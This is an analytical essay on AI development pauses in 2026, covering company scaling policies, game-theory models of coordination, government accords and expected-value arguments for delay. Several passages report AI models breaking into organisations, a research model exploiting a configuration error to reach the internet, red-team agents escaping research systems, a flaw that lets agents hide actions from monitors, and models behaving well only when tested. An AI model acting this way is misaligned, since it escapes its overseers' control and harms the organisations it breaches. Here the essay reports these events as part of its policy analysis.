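Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI advanced faster than its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

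Anthropic (2026) explained that its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy called for.

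Anthropic eased its AI safety restrictions mainly because of competition. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers will set the pace. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of the company's executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

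Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The promises cover "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads all its rivals | to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
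| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | to delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | no delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

A promise would matter most in the third situation, because competitive pressure against caution is strongest then. The first situation may not occur often, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The first two promises also apply only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals.

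GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had. But according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think the company broke its word. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the old policy as binding. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in less than three years. Outsiders have little reason to rely on a stopping rule that a company can rewrite when the rule becomes burdensome.

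OpenAI's promises also depend on its rivals. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and staying somewhat safer than the least careful rival may not be safe enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework, so the clause may change.

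### What they stopped

OpenAI has also promised more generally to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard. It says it acted on this promise after the attack on Hugging Face. The table lists the four occasions in 2026 when the two companies held back training.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | the Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | two weeks |
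| Anthropic, summer | probably its own models' break-ins | higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside tests of hacking ability | several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | a research model reached the internet | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced in November | no incident | the start of training for its next frontier model | at least six weeks |

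*Reinforcement learning* is training that uses feedback to improve how a model behaves, and it usually follows a much longer first stage called pretraining. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), said that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra within a week. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stressed that the company had not paused all research or all training, and had not paused any customer products.

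Less is public about Anthropic's summer pause. The company described it on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations. The timing suggests that the break-ins caused the pause.

OpenAI paused frontier model training after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September. It said that it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as new problems appeared, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but did not announce this until 23 October, so a competitor that wanted to match the pause would have had no public notice for three weeks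 that it was over.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So the pause improved security, but nobody outside the company confirmed that the improvements were enough to justify restarting.

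OpenAI later went further and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that this would be worth the burden for a company acting alone, because research teams might practically have to move into the data centres. OpenAI avoided that problem by giving its models a large stored copy of web content. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so two rivals adopted an inconvenient safeguard at about the same time without any law or treaty. However, neither had to stop training for long, and both had recently learned what their models could do with internet access.

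Anthropic's second delay is more unusual because no accident prompted it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. On the day it was published, 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it.

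### Why stopping alone is hard

A simple game shows why a developer that fears a catastrophe may still carry on. Two developers each decide whether to pause for a long time. If only one continues, it gains four units from its lead and the other loses four. If one continues, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and if both do, the chance is 15%. A catastrophe costs each of them 20 units. The numbers are invented, but they make the incentives easy to follow. The average results for one developer are:

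| Its choice | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −6 |
| Continue | +2 | −3 |

Each side does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue and get −3, although each would get 0 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Shared fear can change the game. If both developers come to believe that a catastrophe would be three times as costly, at 60 units, the results become:

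| Its choice | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −10 |
| Continue | −2 | −9 |

Now each does best by doing what the other does, as in Grace's game about whether to build powerful AI at all. If *q* is the probability that the rival really pauses, pausing is the better choice when:

−10(1 − *q*) > −2*q* − 9(1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above one third. Inspectors could give developers that confidence. Informal trust is harder to establish when there are several rivals. If a company has four rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four will is only 41%. Trust would be unnecessary if developers' fear were above 80 units, because each would then do better to pause even if its rival continued.

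Verification can help even in the first game, but only if cheating has consequences. A developer there would continue even if it were certain that its rival had paused. Suppose, however, that the rival resumes as soon as inspectors catch a violation, so that the cheat gets −3 instead of +2. If inspectors catch a fraction *d* of violations, cheating brings an average of:

2(1 − *d*) − 3*d* = 2 − 5*d*

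Honesty has a value of 0, so cheating is the worse choice once *d* is above 40%. Inspectors could miss some cheating, but they would have to catch the cheat before its lead became decisive.

AI companies have some of the fear but little ability to verify one another's standards. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories held comparable standards. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

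They suggest measuring progress partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures. A shared limit based on perplexity would therefore be hard to enforce, and Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce it. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could help more if rivals trust their reports.

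### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that no court could enforce it. Auditors might eventually give rivals information they lack about one another, but none of these measures limits how fast a company may advance.

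Trump has refused to impose such a limit. He thinks fears about AI are exaggerated, and told reporters in September that the United States would not slow down because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. His government showed in June that it can stop an AI company when it wants to, by banning one of Anthropic's models.

In the week before the accord, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the dangers of AI. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the two governments were setting up a channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according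 to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

A warning channel still needs much preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

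Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In the reported remarks, he discussed cooperation but did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

China may have less to gain from a pause than the game suggests. McGuire says it is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and a pause that froze both countries' positions would keep it in second place. If staying second lowered the follower's payoff by two units, its result from a mutual pause in the second game would fall from 0 to −2, the same as it would get by cheating. It would then have no reason to prefer pausing, even under a trusted agreement. The leader might have to offer something in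 return, such as access to chips. Amodei instead wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Those might lengthen the American lead, so that the United States would lose less by slowing down, but they could also make China less willing to join a slowdown.

Some governments already have binding powers, though none is designed to produce a general pause. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The Commission therefore has considerable influence over developers that want European customers, but it cannot stop a training run in California. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

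California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. These laws make it easier to notice when a company weakens its plan, but the company still sets its own conditions for stopping.

American federal law might eventually go further. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to let the government halt the development of models too powerful to contain. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train successors. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Democratic victories in the midterm elections and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. But Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because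 he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### Earlier cases of restraint

Scientists have paused promising work before they knew how dangerous it was. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976, and relaxed them as researchers found the work less dangerous than they had feared.

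The moratorium lasted about seven months, longer than any AI pause so far, and the scientists mostly respected it. But they had much less to lose by waiting than AI companies do. Most worked at universities on public money, and the agency that funded many of them could withhold grants from anyone who broke the guidelines. Hardly anyone was selling products that depended on the research. Berg's group could also name the experiments that worried them, whereas AI developers do not know which training run will produce a dangerous model.

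States were harder to restrain. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the Asilomar meeting, and then ran a large secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. The convention had no inspection system to detect it.

Nuclear arms control is closer to the problem between the United States and China, because each side feared both the weapons and falling behind. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to war, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The world's stockpile of warheads then roughly doubled, peaking in the mid-1980s. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors, and the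 world's stockpile has since fallen by more than three-quarters.

The planned AI incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but that one did not stop either country from building more weapons, and deep reductions took another quarter of a century. Limiting AI may be harder still, because satellites can count missile silos more easily than they can reveal what a data centre is computing. More warheads were of little use once each side could destroy the other, while better AI might keep bringing money and military advantage. Governments negotiating nuclear limits also did not have to persuade private companies to give up their best product.

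### From eleven days to ten years

The pauses of 2026 show that a leading developer will sometimes stop for safety while its rivals carry on. OpenAI did so twice, under a president who opposed slowing down. However, the pauses served the companies' interests. Another break-in would have damaged their reputations and invited regulation, and they kept selling their existing models throughout. A company also gives up much less in a pause of a few weeks than in the long one in the game, because if it leads by months, it can resume before it loses its place.

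Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the November delay, two weeks after the company went public, so investors did not obviously punish it for delaying. But the rise is poor evidence that investors like delays, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and there were reports that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption.

The ten-year pause that some researchers propose would be more than 300 times as long as OpenAI's in September. It would last many times longer than any company's present lead, and participants could not end it whenever they felt ready. Short voluntary pauses do not test whether inspectors would catch cheats, governments would punish them, or an agreement would survive a change of president. They also do not show that a long pause is impossible, since the United States and China have not tried to negotiate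 one.

Anthropic may soon provide a somewhat harder test. Amodei has said the company could extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be much stronger evidence of restraint if a rival had released a better model in the meantime.

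## Choosing a policy when the probability is disputed

Even if developers and governments can stop, they have to decide whether stopping is worth it. That decision depends on P(doom), as people who argue about it usually assume, but also on how much a pause would change the risk and what would be lost by the delay. These last two are just as hard to estimate.

### When a pause is worth its cost

The *expected value* of a choice is its average result, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that a pause costs 2% of the value of a good future, because cures and economic growth arrive later, and that it removes a third of the risk of an existential catastrophe. The net gain is:

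gain = risk ÷ 3 − 2%

The pause has a net benefit only if the risk is above 6%. The table applies this to five of the estimates from the surveys and panels, ignoring the differences in what they cover. Gains are in percentage points of the value of a good future.

| Risk without a pause | Whose median | Risk removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | tournament superforecasters | 0.13 | −1.87 |
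| 3% | tournament AI experts | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5% | AI researchers, 2023 | 1.67 | −0.33 |
| 10% | AI researchers, 2024 | 3.33 | +1.33 |
| 25% | safety leaders | 8.33 | +6.33 |

The researchers' median crossed the threshold between 2023 and 2024, though rounding probably explains much of the change. A government that relied on the median alone would have changed its mind about a pause.

The threshold is the cost divided by the share of the risk that the pause removes. If the pause cost 0.1% instead of 2%, it would be justified at any risk above 0.3%, which includes even the superforecasters' estimate. If it still cost 2% but removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 20%.

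No estimate of the risk, however high, justifies a pause that increases it, for instance by moving work to less careful developers. If a pause made a catastrophe a tenth more likely, the loss would be 2.04 points at a starting risk of 0.38% and 4.5 points at 25%. People who think the risk is high should therefore expect the largest losses from a badly designed pause.

Someone may also be unsure whether a pause would reduce the risk or increase it. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that it would reduce the risk by a third and a 30% chance that it would increase it by a third, the average reduction is about 13%, and her threshold for supporting a pause rises to 15%. At even odds, the average reduction is zero, so no level of risk would justify a pause.

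### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such expected-value calculations. In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, they warn that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent every future life. Even a tiny probability of extinction then outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's wager. They add that finite stakes can cause the same problem. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify drastic measures based on a guess.

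The calculation above avoids the first problem because it treats the loss from the pause as a share of the same future that the catastrophe would destroy. If the loss were fixed instead, and the future were worth a million times more than assumed, the threshold would fall from 6% to 6 in 100 million, which almost any far-fetched danger could exceed.

Bengio's reply implies that the Pascal's wager objection applies only to people who think the probability is tiny. It applies to somebody who puts the risk at one in a billion and still wants a pause for the sake of trillions of unborn people, but not to somebody who puts the risk at 5%.

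Enormous stakes don't automatically favour a pause either, because a slight chance that a pause leads to permanent tyranny would threaten the same future. If that future is valuable enough, the ordinary drawbacks of a pause hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether a pause raises or lowers total existential risk by some minute amount, which nobody can estimate.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

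In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones keeps the stakes finite by valuing the risk of extinction according to what people already pay to reduce their risk of dying. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. He made up the 1% to illustrate the trade-off. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth having. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and people should stop at once.

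As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If doubling consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, when they have run a total risk of 4%.

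Jones's second model is a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, and how it changes if AI brings infinite consumption or also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
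|---|---|---|---|
| about a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| a quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| an eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because money can improve a person's life only so much. Longer life justifies far more risk, because it adds years of life, which extinction would take away.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the infinite-consumption case, it lowers the acceptable risk in the last two rows to 3.1% and 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones explains this with a population that has the same number of births each year. Doubling lifespans eventually doubles that population, so someone who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange for the longer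 lives. Many people would take that as a reason not to add up welfare in this way. Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and that many would disagree.

The acceptable risk therefore ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on how people value money and future lives and on what AI does for medicine. Most published estimates of P(doom) fall within that range, so even an accurate estimate would not settle which policy to choose.

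Jones also compares using AI with never using it, and says it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that calculated how long pauses should last, and the corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

### How long to wait

Nick Bostrom takes up the question of delay directly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he thinks medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice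 is between now and never, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits are of little use for judging a pause, which would delay superintelligence rather than rule it out. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year reduces it by 2 percentage points. The people who die that year lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about 2 points (2.5% × 80%), so waiting has almost no net benefit. The second column below gives the break-even risk calculated from his formula, and the other columns give his results.

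| Yearly fall in the risk | Waiting pays if the risk is above | Best wait at 5% risk | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The speed of safety research matters as much as the risk itself, and a P(doom) doesn't include it. The best length of time to wait also changes greatly with the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best not to wait. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait is 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is again best not to wait. Adding the assumption that extra years lose some of their value as lives grow longer makes the best wait 4.4 years.

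The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to wait only if the risk is above 48%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait if it is above 13%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, though he says in a comment under it on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that this is the correct view. Leaving out later generations is a serious omission, because extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom showed in 2003 that if those generations count equally, lowering existential risk can justify even a very long delay.

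He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan works only if developers can contain the system while they study it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can still do harm. Barnett would object that someone can also copy the model once it exists.

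### Separating evidence from ignorance

All these calculations need a single probability, which can hide how little anyone knows. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two further measures. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can then give three different answers about rolling a star:

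- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that it will happen. You know of one star among six faces, so Belief is 1/6.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against it. Only two faces are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- Probability, judged from the faces you have seen, is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, here the three unseen faces. For AI, Lohn would ask experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. The three answers add up to 1, and he calculates the probability from the first two:

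probability = certainty of catastrophe ÷ (certainty of catastrophe + certainty of no catastrophe)

Two experts can both arrive at 0.25 in very different ways:

| | Certain of catastrophe (Belief) | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

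The first expert claims to know everything relevant, so a policymaker who trusts her has no reason to pay for more research and can go straight to weighing costs and benefits. The second has almost no evidence either way. If his certainty that no catastrophe would happen rose slightly, from 0.003 to 0.009, his probability of catastrophe would fall from 25% to 10%. In his case, more research could be very valuable, and it would be reckless to make an irreversible decision based on the 25% figure.

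Lohn also shows that people whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 (0.1% and 25%) could have the same Belief in catastrophe. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against it.

His method has difficulties, some of which he acknowledges. Experts may be no better at judging their ignorance than at judging the risk, and there are several rules for combining their answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, it is only 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. The measures also don't determine which policy to choose. With a threshold of 6%, the second expert's Belief is far too low to justify a pause, but his Plausibility is far more than enough.

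Ignorance matters most if people can reduce it before they decide. Suppose that the risk is 1% if alignment is easy and 49% if it is hard, and that the two are equally likely. Suppose also that a good future with superintelligence is worth 1, a future without it 0.6, and a catastrophe 0. Building immediately is then worth 0.75 on average, more than the 0.6 from never building. But if research first showed whether alignment was easy or hard, developers could choose to build only if it was easy, and the average would rise to 0.795. That gain, 4.5% of the value of a good future, is larger than the 2% lost to the pause in the first example.

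But if the research gave the right answer only four times in five, it would be worth nothing, because people would go ahead even after a bad result. The risk would then be about 39%, and building would still be worth slightly more than 0.6. Models that recognise tests make the research less reliable, so they weaken one of the main reasons for pausing, as well as the safeguards.

### Precaution when delay is also risky

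The *precautionary principle* supports acting before the probability is settled. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stricter versions forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says that if all countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI that matches human experts. Because they can't, he also wants research on how to control such systems.

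Bostrom's main objection is that waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and other existential risks continue. Applied strictly, the precautionary principle would forbid both launching superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and delaying it, because people it could have saved might die. The long American ban on trials of strep A vaccines was also a precaution, and the disease kept killing people during the ban.

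Bengio replies that doubling life expectancy is not worth much if it comes with a risk that everyone dies, and that it may be better to cure cancer a little later. This can be consistent with Jones, whose models justify a risk of more than 25% for the same gain, because Jones compares taking the gamble with never taking it, while Bengio compares taking it now with taking it later. A 20% risk might be better than never having the cure and still be foolish to take now if five more years of research would halve it.

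The principle is most useful for choosing between a mistake that people can correct and one that they cannot. A pause of a year or two is easy to reverse, unlike extinction, so the principle favours caution as long as the pause really is temporary. Bostrom warns that a pause could be extended repeatedly, because the people in charge would always have some reason to prefer a later date. He also worries that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will refuse another when they need it. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its own lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a rival catches up, though this also means it would be short.

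### Policies that do not depend on one number

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. In November 2025 they tried to find some with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and to advance very rapidly once it automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have said in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, but the two sides agreed on several policies in a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to an abstract, the article calls for developers to be transparent and submit to independent audits, and for governments to be able to track AI progress. It also opposes letting AI control critical systems on its own or improve itself without monitoring.

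Four kinds of measure have a use at both ends of the range:

| Measure | If the risk is very low | If the risk is high | Main weakness if the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | helps companies fix ordinary faults | shows whether safeguards fail together | the worst failure may come without a smaller one first |
| Outside audits | let customers check companies' claims | help rivals trust one another enough to slow down | models may behave well only when tested |
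| Resilience | limits natural epidemics and ordinary cyberattacks | may stop a disaster from growing | weak against an AI system that keeps attacking |
| Capacity to pause | costs something and may never be needed | lets governments stop quickly | somebody must decide to use it in time |

Even people with low estimates have reason to pay for such measures. If a package of them reduced the value of a good future by 0.01% but removed a twentieth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.2%, which is below the superforecasters' 0.38%. At the $10 million that Jones uses as a typical value for preventing one death, removing a twentieth of a 0.38% risk would be worth about $1,900 to each person who faced it. The effect of these measures on existential risk is unknown, but even a small reduction would justify a modest cost.

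The capacity to pause has value even to a sceptic, because new evidence could later justify using it. Suppose she sees a 1% chance of evidence that would justify a risk estimate of 25%. At that estimate, the pause in the first table is worth 6.3 points, so being able to order one is worth about 0.06% of a good future to her now. Someone who sees a 10% chance of such evidence should value the capacity at 0.6%. Both figures halve if the government would act on the evidence only half the time. Officials could abuse the power to order a pause, so even a sceptic who accepts this calculation might insist on published rules and an automatic end date.

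These measures are unlikely to be enough if the risk is high. If together they removed a fifth of it, a superforecaster's estimate would fall from 0.38% to 0.30%, and a safety leader's from 25% to 20%. The superforecaster could reasonably stop there. For the safety leader, a pause that removed a third of the remaining risk would still have a net benefit of 4.7 percentage points. Agreeing on these measures would therefore do little to settle the main dispute about a pause.

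The capacity to pause closes that gap only if a clear warning comes in time. If MacAskill is right that weaker systems will give useful evidence, governments can prepare now, agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, and stop when it happens. If Irving is right that such evidence will not settle the matter in time, the chance to pause may pass before governments use it. Someone who expects that and thinks the risk is high has good reason to want a pause before the evidence is clear, provided she also has grounds to believe a pause would lower the risk.
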